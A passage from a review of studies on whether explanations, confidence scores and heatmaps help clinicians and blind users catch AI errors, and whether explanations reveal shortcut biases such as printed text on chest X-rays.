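The researchers randomly assigned each radiologist to one of four groups. One group of 24 worked without AI, and the others received one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, with any errors left in.

| Advice from GPT-4 | Radiologists | Accuracy of the advice | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 24 | 75% | +5.0 points |
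| List of five possible diagnoses with reasons | 30 | 65% (first on the list), 80% (anywhere on it) | +2.5 points |
| Diagnosis with step-by-step reasons | 23 | 80% | +12.2 points |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasons was significant. Their lead was 7.2 points over the short answer (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points over the list. After adjustment for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics, the lead over the short answer was significant only at the 10% level.

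The journal article dates the experiment to late November 2025, but that must be wrong, because *The Effect of Medical Explanations From Large Language Models on Diagnostic Decisions* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2025) reported the same results in March 2025. The experiment used a version of GPT-4 from early 2024, which is far behind current models.

### Whether GPT-4 used the scans

GPT-4 received both the description and the scans, but the description often included what the scans showed. For example, the description of one patient, a woman with a painful eye, mentioned a mass in the eye socket, numerous masses in the liver and disease in the vertebrae. A model could suggest a cancer that had spread from the eye based on this text alone, and GPT-4's reasons for that diagnosis mostly repeated the description.

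Spitzer and colleagues did not test GPT-4 without the scans, so their results cannot show how much the scans contributed. Other results suggest the scans may have contributed little. In *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models*, OpenAI's o3 answered 67% of questions on a Japanese radiology board examination correctly without the images and 72% with them, a difference that was not significant.

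If GPT-4 supports a diagnosis with findings from the description, the radiologists can look for them in the same 55 words and judge whether they fit the diagnosis. To check a written explanation based on the image alone, they would have to find a faint shadow in an X-ray and decide whether the text describes it correctly.

### How the radiologists used GPT-4's advice

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasons help doctors identify and correct the model's errors. LMU University Hospital gives the same interpretation in *Medical diagnoses* (2026), its announcement of the study. The table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4. For the list, only the first diagnosis counts.

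| GPT-4's diagnosis | GPT-4's explanation | Short answer | List | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Correct | 90% | 88% | 91% |
| Right | Incorrect | 81% | 75% | 94% |
| Wrong | Correct | 25% | 63% | no such cases |
| Wrong | Incorrect | 31% | 80% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasons rejected wrong diagnoses much more often than those who saw a list, but not more often than those who saw a short answer. The short-answer group followed wrong advice 25% or 31% of the time. The conclusion about correcting errors therefore holds only in comparison with the list. The clearest difference from the short-answer group is that radiologists who saw step-by-step reasons accepted more of the right diagnoses whose explanations contained errors. That helped them, but it doesn't suggest that they judged the diagnosis by the quality of the reasons.

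Asking GPT-4 to reason in steps changed its diagnoses as well as its explanations. It got 16 of the 20 cases right, compared with 15 when it gave a short answer. The extra correct case could raise the radiologists' accuracy by up to 5 percentage points if none of them would have solved it alone, so it could account for a good part of the 7.2-point lead. GPT-4 alone was also more accurate than any group of radiologists, so the explanations may have raised accuracy just by persuading radiologists to agree with it. Bansal and colleagues found this flaw in earlier experiments.

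Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove the effect of better advice in two ways. First, they ran a regression that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and the explanation were correct, and step-by-step reasons still had an advantage. Second, they kept only the cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were either correct in all three formats or incorrect in all three. Accuracy in these cases was 90% with the short answer, 96% with the list and 94% with step-by-step reasons, and the advantage of step-by-step reasons was no longer significant. The percentages and group sizes fit a set of only eight cases. Because the radiologists did so well, GPT-4 was probably right in nearly all of these cases, so the comparison provides little evidence of how people respond to wrong advice.

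The list did badly for a different reason. Radiologists often stayed with its first entry, even though the right diagnosis came second in three of the seven cases where the first was wrong. The researchers suggest that five named options make the list seem complete, so doctors stop looking for others. The lists were slightly longer than the step-by-step reasons, at 209 words compared with 189, so length alone does not explain why the reasons helped and the lists did not.

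### Better reasons for wrong diagnoses

A study by radiologists at Seoul National University Hospital, published in *Radiology* in August 2026, measured how persuasive each piece of reasoning was, which neither of the previous experiments did. According to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases from X-ray, CT, MRI and PET scans. RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap* adds that they first worked without help and then received advice from one of two models, assigned at random. They chose among several diagnoses and saw the model's reasons for its choice.

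The researchers deliberately included a model that was usually wrong. GPT-5 received patient information and radiologists' descriptions of the images, and was right 76% of the time. GPT-4o received the images without descriptions and was right 27% of the time. The descriptions probably explain much of this gap, but GPT-5 is also the stronger model, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap is due to the descriptions.

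Better reasons made readers less likely to reject a right suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) and more likely to accept a wrong one (odds ratio 1.71). At these ratios, a reader who would otherwise accept 40% of wrong suggestions would accept 53%, and a reader who would otherwise reject 20% of right suggestions would reject about 16%.

One patient had a tumour of the membrane around the lungs, but the model suggested a synovial sarcoma, which is a different tumour. Its reasons described a well-defined nodule and how the nodule took up contrast dye, and they scored 4 out of 5 for quality. Four of five readers accepted the wrong diagnosis. In another case, the model correctly identified a fungal infection, and its reasons scored 5 out of 5. Three of five readers had been wrong at first, but all five then chose the right answer. In Kayser and colleagues' terms, the first case is misleading and the second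 is convincing.

The study did not assign good and bad reasons at random. A model may write better reasons when a wrong diagnosis resembles the right one, and readers would find such a diagnosis tempting even without the reasons. All the advice came with reasons, so the odds ratios compare better reasons with worse ones and don't show whether readers would have done better without any.

### Heatmaps that exposed a biased model

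In the Seoul study, wrong advice could come with good reasons. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested the opposite case, in which the explanation showed that the model was using the wrong evidence. The University of Michigan researchers recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They then estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

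Each participant first diagnosed two patients without AI. They then diagnosed six more with a model's predictions, and half the participants also saw heatmaps. Three of the six predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and three from models the researchers had deliberately biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or older. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, that are irrelevant to pneumonia.

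| Predictions | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to the accuracy of 73.0% without AI. With a biased model, participants who saw heatmaps were 2.3 percentage points more accurate than those who did not (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heatmaps may have helped somewhat, but even a benefit of 7.2 points would have left accuracy about 4 points below the level without AI.

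These heatmaps showed what the model relied on and looked different when it relied on the wrong things, yet participants either did not recognise the problem or did not act on it. Jabbour told the university that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating. A bright patch over the spine shows which part of the image the model used, but readers have to work out that the model was relying on the patient's age. A sentence such as "the patient is over 80" would have made the cause explicit, but the experiment did not include written explanations.

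Other doctors gained little from heatmaps even when the AI was not deliberately biased. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with its prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

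### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in many ways at once. *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (Radiological Society of North America, RSNA, 2024) describes another experiment in the table, in which 220 physicians each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI.

| Study | Participants | Advice that was right | Group with advice but no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
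| Kayser and colleagues | 85 doctors and students, mostly not radiologists | 70% | Yes |
| Spitzer and colleagues | 101 radiologists | 65% to 80% | Short answer, often with a reason |
| Seoul study (AuntMinnie) | 10 readers of chest images | 76% or 27% | No |
| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 hospital clinicians | Not fixed, half from biased models | Yes |
| Simulated AI (RSNA) | 132 radiologists and 88 other physicians | 75% | No |

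Much of the apparent conflict arises because the two studies' figures measure different comparisons. Spitzer and colleagues report a gain of 12.2 points over radiologists who had no AI, so the figure includes the benefit of the advice itself. In the X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues, everyone received advice, and the loss of 7.3 points is for text relative to another kind of explanation, only in cases where the advice was wrong. The most comparable results are for accuracy over all cases with and without a written explanation. One study found no significant difference, and the other found a gain of 7.2 points that could be close to zero given its confidence interval.

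Even this comparison is imperfect, because the short answers also included some explanation. They averaged 63 words, and the one for the woman with the painful eye listed the findings that supported the diagnosis. The 7.2 points therefore measure the benefit of long, structured reasons over brief ones. The text in the X-ray experiment may be more like the brief reasons than the step-by-step ones.

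The studies also measure over-reliance differently. In the X-ray experiment, people judged one suggested finding, so anyone who rejected a wrong suggestion was right. The radiologists who wrote their own diagnoses could reject GPT-4's wrong answer and still be wrong. They followed wrong advice 30% of the time, but their accuracy when the advice was wrong could be below 70%. The 30% also includes radiologists who would have made the same mistake alone. This study can't separate them out because, unlike the one in Seoul, it did not record their first answers.

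Differences in the model's error rate are unlikely to explain the gap between the two main experiments. If text makes people accept 3 more of every 100 right suggestions and 7 more of every 100 wrong ones, as in the earlier calculation, then raising the model's accuracy from 70% to 80% changes the effect of text on people's accuracy from zero to 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 7 = 1 point. With a model that is right only 27% of the time, text would lower their accuracy by 4.3 points. The calculation assumes that people respond the same way to good and bad models, but no study here tested this by changing only the model's error rate and keeping the explanations identical.

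The experiments isolate the format of the explanation better than any other factor. Kayser and colleagues kept the classifier the same and showed every participant all four versions, so they could compare text, heatmaps and their combination directly. The physicians in the RSNA report saw either boxes around the suspicious area or similar images from earlier patients. When the advice was right, they were 92.8% accurate with boxes and 85.3% with similar images. When it was wrong, they were 23.6% accurate with boxes and 26.1% with similar images, with no evidence of a real difference. Physicians also accepted or rejected the advice faster when they saw boxes, whether or not it was right. So a visual explanation can encourage quick acceptance too, at least if it points to a place where a doctor would expect to find disease.

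The effect of expertise is harder to isolate. In the Seoul study, expert readers were less likely to accept wrong suggestions (odds ratio 0.54), and in the dermatology experiment doctors deferred to the AI less than medical students did. This could explain why radiologists did not follow more wrong advice when it came with step-by-step reasons. But experts should also have less room to improve. Morton, in *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, reports that annotations on chest X-rays significantly improved the accuracy of internal medicine and emergency doctors but not of radiologists. AuntMinnie's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers, but experts not so much* describes the same pattern when a language model helped people read brain scans. Yet the radiologists in the study by Spitzer and colleagues appeared to gain more from explanations than the doctors and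 students who read X-rays, the opposite of what these results would lead us to expect.

In that study, step-by-step reasons tended to do best among radiologists with either more or less than 12 years of experience. But all of them were specialists, and their task, explanations and model differed from those of the X-ray participants, as did their training. None of these studies separated these factors, which an experiment could do by giving radiologists and other doctors the same cases and diagnoses, with either no reasons or step-by-step reasons.

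## Ways to make explanations reveal unreliable answers

A blind person who photographs a medicine bottle and asks for the dose cannot check the answer against the label. Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, had 20 blind and low-vision people use an app built on GPT-4o for two weeks. The app's first descriptions of photographs averaged 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy. But when users asked follow-up questions, it answered 22.2% incorrectly and declined to answer another 10.8%. Questions about text and graphics had the worst answers, with hallucinations in 34.6% of them. Some were hard to notice, such as 100 mg in place of 200 mg. Users still rated the app's trustworthiness 3.76 out of 5, although all of them had experience with such apps.

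Errors don't always lower trust, because users may blame themselves. *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) reports that these users often blame small errors on the lighting or how they held the camera, and that they cannot tell a bad photo from a bad prediction. *Say It My Way* (2026) describes people who checked answers by repeating a question, comparing several AI tools or, for things like medication labels, asking a sighted person. These checks take time, and a sighted person is not always available.

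Users can miss errors even when they can see the image. In *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations*, Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave volunteers 15 seconds to find the wrong word in a short description of a picture. All five people who judged one picture noticed that the sky was not "cloudless", but only one in five noticed that a boat was not made of wood.

### Two scores for an explanation

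He and colleagues propose checking the explanation automatically and showing the user the result as a score. Their first score, Visual Fidelity, is the share of an explanation's claims about the image that a second model confirms. A language model turns each visual detail in the explanation into a question to which "yes" would confirm the detail, such as "Is there a clock on the building?" A vision-language model then looks at the image and answers each question. If *K* is the number of questions and *a<sub>j</sub>* the answer to question *j*, the score for explanation *E* is

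$$S_{\text{VF}}(E)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\,[a_j=\text{yes}]$$

When a model wrongly said a photograph was taken at noon, its explanation cited a clock that was in the photograph and midday shadows that were not. The explanation's Visual Fidelity score was 0.50.

The second score, Contrastiveness, measures how strongly the explanation supports the chosen answer relative to the alternatives. A language model first masks every mention of an answer option, so that an explanation can't earn a high score by repeating "noon". It also turns each option into a statement, such as "The photo reflects noon". Another model estimates the probability that the masked explanation *E′* implies each statement *h<sub>j</sub>*. With *h*<sub>0</sub> for the statement of the chosen answer,

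$$S_{\text{Con}}(E)=\frac{P(E'\text{ implies }h_0)}{\sum_j P(E'\text{ implies }h_j)}$$

The probabilities for the photograph were 0.98 for noon, 0.72 for afternoon, 0.01 for morning and almost zero for dawn. Contrastiveness was therefore 0.98/1.71 = 0.57. An older score that considers only the chosen answer gave this explanation 0.98, because a clock and some shadows support "noon", although they support "afternoon" nearly as well.

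Multiplying the two scores gives 0.50 × 0.57, or about 0.29. The product is high only if the details are true and favour the answer. For the mallard, "because there is a jetty behind it" has a Visual Fidelity of 1, but it supports "duck" and "goose" equally, so with two options its Contrastiveness is 0.5. The glossy green head strongly favours "duck" but is not in the photograph, so its Visual Fidelity and the product are both 0, although the answer is right.

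Neither score measures faithfulness. The checks don't involve the model that gave the answer, so a true and convincing reason scores well even if it had no influence on that answer.

### Participants who could not see the image

He and colleagues tested the scores with 30 participants for each condition and question set. Each participant judged ten answers from LLaVA-1.5, five right and five wrong, without seeing the images, and could reply "unsure". The table shows results for A-OKVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that require some general knowledge. Its counts are calculated from the reported percentages.

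| Shown with the explanation | Right answers accepted (of 150) | Wrong answers accepted (of 150) | Accuracy without "unsure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 118 | 91 | 59.1% |
| Random number | 104 | 76 | 59.9% |
| Visual Fidelity | 124 | 88 | 62.9% |
| Contrastiveness | 127 | 85 | 64.1% |
| Both scores | 122 | 73 | 66.4% |
| Product of the scores | 122 | 68 | 70.2% |

The product raised accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and lowered over-reliance by 15.4 points, from 60.7% to 45.3%. These over-reliance percentages only make sense as shares of the wrong answers, including those that left people unsure, although He and colleagues define over-reliance differently.

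A random number also lowered over-reliance, by 10 points, presumably because low numbers made people doubtful, but it made them doubt right answers almost as much. The product did help people tell right answers from wrong ones. If we treat "unsure" as not accepting, *d′*, the measure of discrimination from signal detection theory, is 1.01 with the product, compared with 0.52 with no score and 0.49 with the random number.

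Leaving out the "unsure" responses makes the result look only slightly better. If we count them as failures, accuracy still rises by 9.7 points, from 54.0% to 63.7%.

A more serious limit is that the comparison group saw an explanation without a score, so the main experiment can't show whether a scored explanation is better than no explanation at all. In a follow-up by He and colleagues, people saw the answer first, then the explanation, then a score. When they had seen only the answer, the seven A-OKVQA groups were unsure 63% to 86% of the time. The explanation cut this to between 17% and 38%, but accuracy among people who made a choice stayed at about 60%. Adding a score left at most 10% unsure and raised accuracy to about 63%, a much smaller gain than in the main experiment. However, no group in the follow-up saw the product.

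The participants were crowd workers with degrees judging strangers' photographs, and He and colleagues did not specifically recruit blind or low-vision users. A blind person asking about a bottle in their own kitchen may know roughly what it should be, which could make a score more useful or less necessary.

### What to show the user

Changing the label on the number had little effect on accuracy when the number was the product. Accuracy was between 67.5% and 70.2% whether the screen described it as a measure of accurate details, a measure of ruling out other choices, or the AI's confidence in the explanation. Accuracy with contrastiveness alone varied more, from 64.1% under its own label to 69.1% under the general confidence label.

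Replacing the Visual Fidelity number with words helped more. Participants saw up to two details that the checking model had confirmed and up to two that it had not, and accuracy on A-OKVQA rose from 62.9% to 68.6%. On VizWiz, a set of questions blind people asked about their own photographs, accuracy was 59.4% with no score, 64.7% with the number and 69.1% with the words. A list of details also gives a blind user something to follow up, such as by retaking the photograph. But Contrastiveness worked worse in words than as a number, and He and colleagues did not test it with users on VizWiz.

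Better calibrated scores also helped more. A score is well calibrated if, among answers that score about 0.8, about 80% are right. The expected calibration error sorts *N* answers into groups by score and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size *n<sub>b</sub>*:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\,\text{share right}_b-\text{average score}_b\,\big|$$

He and colleagues showed users four different scores under the same label. Users were least accurate (61.3%) with Visual Fidelity, which had the largest calibration error (0.27), and most accurate (70.2%) with the product, which had the smallest (0.13). Calibration error explained about 60% of the variation in accuracy, though four scores are very few for such an estimate.

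### Where the scores fail

GPT-4o did the checking. Experts examined 210 of its questions and judged 95% of its answers correct, but an explanation usually contains several claims. If an explanation contains five claims and the errors are independent, GPT-4o has a 77% chance (0.95<sup>5</sup>) of checking them all correctly.

GPT-4o was also much more accurate than the model it was checking, answering 91.0% of the A-OKVQA questions correctly compared with 69.6% for LLaVA-1.5. An app with access to GPT-4o could give users its answer instead of a score for LLaVA's explanation. He and colleagues partly meet this objection by trying two smaller checking models. One of them, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, separated right from wrong answers at least as well as GPT-4o did, but it is also a better model than LLaVA-1.5. When GPT-4o checked its own explanations on A-OKVQA, Visual Fidelity was only 0.085 higher for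 right answers than for wrong ones, while the difference for LLaVA's explanations was 0.181. All the answers in the main user study came from LLaVA, so the study doesn't show how well people do when a model checks itself.

Across three models and three sets of questions, the product averaged 0.161 higher for right answers than for wrong ones. For GPT-4o on VizWiz, however, it was 0.082 lower, a difference that was not statistically significant. Part of the problem was that some valid answers were marked wrong. An expert reviewed 20 of GPT-4o's supposedly wrong answers with high Visual Fidelity and found 12 valid, such as "downtown Toronto" where the official answer was "tall buildings". For LLaVA, only 3 of 20 such answers were valid, so strict marking doesn't explain every failure.

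Another problem with Contrastiveness is that it needs a list of alternative answers, which open questions don't provide. For VizWiz, GPT-4o was given the correct answer and wrote three plausible but wrong options. Most questions blind users ask come without options, and an app would not have the correct answer needed to generate them this way.

### Maps of likely errors

An older approach was to improve the heatmap. In *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*, Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021) noticed that people expected a right answer whenever an attention map covered the relevant part of the image. Yet a model could attend to a dump truck and still call it a pickup, and the maps matched the regions that people look at almost equally well for right answers (a correlation of 0.32) and wrong ones (0.31).

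Ray and colleagues therefore trained a second network to predict when the model would fail, and applied Grad-CAM to that prediction. The resulting error map highlights the regions that led the second network to predict failure, in this case the truck. Participants saw the image and guessed whether the model would answer correctly. They were right 57.2% of the time with no map, 56.9% with an ordinary attention map and 60.0% with an error map and an improved attention map. These differences are too small for the "30%" improvement in the abstract to mean percentage points.

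The change came mostly from users doubting more answers. Their accuracy rose from 49.3% to 60.4% on wrong answers but fell from 64.0% to 59.5% on right ones. A different attention map, shown with the same error map, produced small gains on both. The network behind the error map predicted failures with about 70% accuracy, so users would probably have done better if they had seen its prediction instead of the map. Blind people can't use these maps, or the heatmaps that partly offset the effect of persuasive text on doctors reading X-rays.

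### Stated uncertainty

A model's own confidence takes less computation to obtain than a second model's checks. He and colleagues compared their scores with the probability that LLaVA gave to the first token of its answer. On A-OKVQA, this plain confidence had a calibration error of 0.046, far lower than the product's 0.164, although the product separated right and wrong answers more widely. On MMMU-Pro, a set of harder questions from many academic subjects, the product was better calibrated, with an error of 0.144 compared with 0.356 for plain confidence. No participant saw the plain confidence, but if calibration matters as much as He and colleagues find, showing it might have helped just as much on A-OKVQA.

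Many commercial models do not reveal these probabilities. Users can instead ask a model how sure it is, but its answer may be unreliable. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) gave small models increasingly murky images and asked how confident they were, using three wordings. The wording changed the confidence that Qwen3-VL-2B and InternVL3.5-2B reported, but their confidence did not follow their accuracy with any of the wordings. These models have only about two billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

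*Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to state its confidence in a whole report or in each sentence. This improved calibration without making the reports worse. The clinical evaluation compared the model's confidence with three raters' judgements of 50 reports, but did not test whether doctors make better decisions when they see the confidence scores. Confidence in single sentences seems more useful, because a long description can describe the furniture correctly but misstate a price.

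### Showing where models disagree

Blind users already compare apps, and Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) automated the comparison in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*. They collected nine descriptions of each image, three each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Another model merged the nine into one text with the variants side by side, such as "a marble or glass or wood top", and summarized where the models agreed and disagreed. Fifteen blind and low-vision people then looked for unreliable claims.

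| | One description | List of nine | Merged text and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Perceived reliability (1 to 7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

The extra flags were mostly justified. When participants called a claim false or speculative, they were right in 18 of 23 cases with one description and 91 of 104 with the merged version. This is the most direct evidence that a remedy can help blind people find errors themselves, but the increase overstates the benefit because nine descriptions contain more errors than one. Chen, Iyer and Pavel also chose images on which the models were likely to disagree, which made lower trust appropriate. With easy images, the same display might make people doubt good descriptions over trivial differences, and it cannot reveal an error that all the models share.

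Agreement can even make such an error more persuasive. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to assess used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants also saw what the AI concluded from each source separately. Seeing these conclusions made people follow the advice more often when the two agreed, whether the advice was right or wrong, but had no effect when they disagreed. The researchers made the AI right 75% of the time in both cases, so agreement was not a sign of accuracy. In practice it often will be, but participants relied on it without knowing whether it was.

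The tasks in the two experiments also differed. Chen, Iyer and Pavel told participants to look for unreliable claims, while the car buyers had to make a decision and could ignore the conflict. Blind users of an everyday app are closer to the car buyers in this respect.

### Deciding first

Scores, error maps and displays of disagreement all give users information about the system's reliability. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes this approach from cognitive forcing, which makes users weigh the evidence themselves, for instance by having them commit to an answer before they see the AI's.

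*AI Watchdog* (2026) concludes from earlier experiments that forcing reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make a single decision. It also cites a study in which three forcing measures did not reduce bias among 373 participants who assessed the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. The measures worked least well for people who don't much enjoy hard thinking. In the dermatology experiment, diagnosing first was associated with somewhat less deference to the AI but no clear gain in accuracy.

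*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that users often found the most effective forcing measures frustrating or cumbersome, so an app that relied on them could lose users.

Blind users can't form a first opinion from the photograph, but they may have one from another source. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026) describes people who check a system by testing it on something they already know or by using another sense. Someone who has felt the shape of a bottle could say what they expect it to be before hearing the system's answer. None of these experiments tested whether that would help.

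### Holding explanations or answers back

If explanations mostly make people accept more answers, they should help most when people trust a model too little. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested this by showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust was low. Under-reliance fell and decisions became more accurate, but the tasks did not involve images. An app would also have to keep estimating each user's trust as it changed. Even then, a persuasive explanation could remove justified doubt, for example when the model has just made several mistakes.

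Users may not want an app to decide when to show them explanations. Participants in *Less or More* (2025) preferred explanations that were always there to ones that appeared only at certain moments.

A system can also withhold the answer itself when it is likely to mislead. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians, who had to judge a condition unaided when the AI withheld its prediction. This limited the harm from wrong predictions, but the clinicians missed more conditions. They could at least examine the case themselves, whereas a blind person whose app declines to read a medicine label may have to wait for someone who can see it.

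## Finding biases with explanations

Withholding doubtful answers protects users, but developers still have to find and correct the faults that made the answers doubtful. Painting out the buoy beside the mallard confirmed a bias that the experimenters already suspected. Explanations would be most useful if they could help with the harder task of discovering biases that nobody suspects.

### Printed text on X-rays

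A model shows a Clever Hans effect when it gives right answers for the wrong reasons. The term comes from Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was responding to small changes in its handler's posture and expression (*Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, 2026).

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, found such effects in CLIP and in PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP with further training on radiology images and their captions. They asked why a model treats two images as similar. If Φ<sub>k</sub>(*x*) is the *k*-th number in the vector of image *x*, the similarity of two images is a sum of products. Their method, BiLRP, uses layer-wise relevance propagation to divide each number among the patches of its image. With *r<sub>ki</sub>* for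 the share of patch *i* in the first image and *r′<sub>kj</sub>* for the share of patch *j* in the second, the pair of patches contributes *R<sub>ij</sub>*:

$$\text{similarity}=\sum_k \Phi_k(x)\,\Phi_k(x'),\qquad R_{ij}=\sum_k r_{ki}\,r'_{kj}$$

Suppose each vector has only two numbers, one that responds to printed text and one that responds to lung tissue. For two X-rays with the values (3, 1) and (2, 1), the similarity is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. If the text values come entirely from a printed label in each image, the two labels account for 6 of the 7.

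Kauffmann and colleagues simulated the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when few scans were available. They combined 2,597 chest X-rays without COVID-19 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 535 from a public collection on GitHub, of which 342 showed the disease. A classifier that used PubMedCLIP's image vectors reached an accuracy of 88.6%, averaged over the two classes. It classified all the NIH images correctly, but misclassified 10 of the 25 GitHub test images without COVID-19 (40%) as showing the disease.

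Kauffmann and colleagues applied BiLRP to pairs of COVID-19 scans and found that the similarity came from text printed on both images. The classifier probably inherited this shortcut, which would explain why it struggled to separate patients with and without COVID-19 within the GitHub collection. BiLRP did not need the scans' diagnoses or sources. Splitting the accuracy by source also reveals the false alarms, but someone has to know the sources and think to compare them.

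With the original CLIP, BiLRP showed that two photographs of garbage trucks matched partly because of a logo in the corner. To test this, the researchers pasted the logo onto every photograph in a set of truck images. The accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, while an ordinary image classifier lost only 0.6 points. Earlier work had already found that other classifiers relied on logos to recognise garbage trucks.

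A third result is weaker. In photographs of people with fish, CLIP's similarities came from the people's faces. When Kauffmann and colleagues kept only images with people and rebalanced the classes, CLIP's accuracy fell by 2.7 points and the ordinary classifier's by 2.0, so the focus on faces did little extra harm there. *Nature Machine Intelligence* later published the study as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*.

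### When nobody suspects the shortcut

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut to someone who isn't already looking for it. The researchers used ordinary image classifiers, not vision-language models, so that they could plant the shortcut themselves. The classifiers estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis in knee X-rays or recognised dog breeds. To plant a shortcut, the researchers added a hospital tag or a pattern of stripes to the training images of one class, or blurred the background of those images.

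They then checked that each model had learned the shortcut. They added the planted signal to images that the model had assigned to other classes and counted how many predictions switched to the signal's class. A model counted as relying on the shortcut if more than 85% switched, and as sound if fewer than 10% did for any signal.

The study covered heatmaps from four methods, rankings of the training images that most influenced a prediction, and TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on concepts the user supplies. If an image contained the hospital tag, heatmaps of the shortcut model usually highlighted it. On the bone-age task, their similarity to an ideal map of the tag was between 0.65 and 0.81, where 1 means identical. But the similarity was also between 0.46 and 0.61 for heatmaps of the sound model, which ignored the tag. A bright patch over a tag is therefore weak evidence that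 the model relies on the tag. None of the heatmap methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers looked for it.

TCAV detected the tag and the stripes and gave fewer false alarms, but only if the list of concepts included them. With only ordinary medical concepts on the list, the statistical test could not distinguish the shortcut model from the sound one. Adebayo and colleagues did not test dictionaries of features learned from a model's own vectors, which don't need such a list.

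They also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some had received a warning about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| Participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
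|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation was effective without a warning, and that only TCAV was effective with one. Their standard was that people should reject the shortcut model. Without a warning, all three kinds of explanation did lower the median rating of that model from 4 to 3, and the study marks these differences as significant, but a rating of 3 is not a rejection. The influential training images also lowered the rating of the sound model just as much, so they only made people more doubtful of both models.

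Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations contain more information than people can see. They trained 200 models on simple drawings of shapes, 100 with a planted shortcut and 100 without. They then trained a classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind to predict which kind had produced an explanation, and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each. An accuracy of 50% would mean that the explanations contained no usable information.

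When the shortcut was a vertical stripe, the classifier was right 83% of the time with heatmaps, 88% with influential training images and 71% with concepts. When the stripe was absent from shapes in the class that normally had it, heatmaps still gave 90% accuracy. Cardozo and colleagues also showed that the earlier similarity scores are hard to interpret, because on images without the shortcut, heatmaps from an invented ideal method and heatmaps of pure noise both scored 0.99.

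This reply relies on information that developers usually lack. The classifier learned from dozens of models that had the same planted stripe and were labelled as having it. A developer usually has one model, no fault-free copy to compare it with and no examples of the unknown fault. The results suggest that better tools could find warning signs in explanations, but not that people can already do so.

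The X-ray case is consistent with the negative results. The images that Kauffmann and colleagues examined contained the printed text, which occupied its own part of the image and which anyone could see wasn't a sign of disease. A blurred background isn't confined to a separate part of the image, and not everyone would recognize it as irrelevant. If a tag isn't in the image at all, a heatmap can't highlight it.

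### Comparing top results with the whole collection

One heatmap covers one image, so a person may have to read many before a pattern appears. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Spelunka*, look for the pattern directly. Their method, SPELUNKA, examines which images a contrastive model ranks highest for a query. It requires no labels and no list of suspected biases:

1. A captioning model, BLIP, describes every image in a collection.
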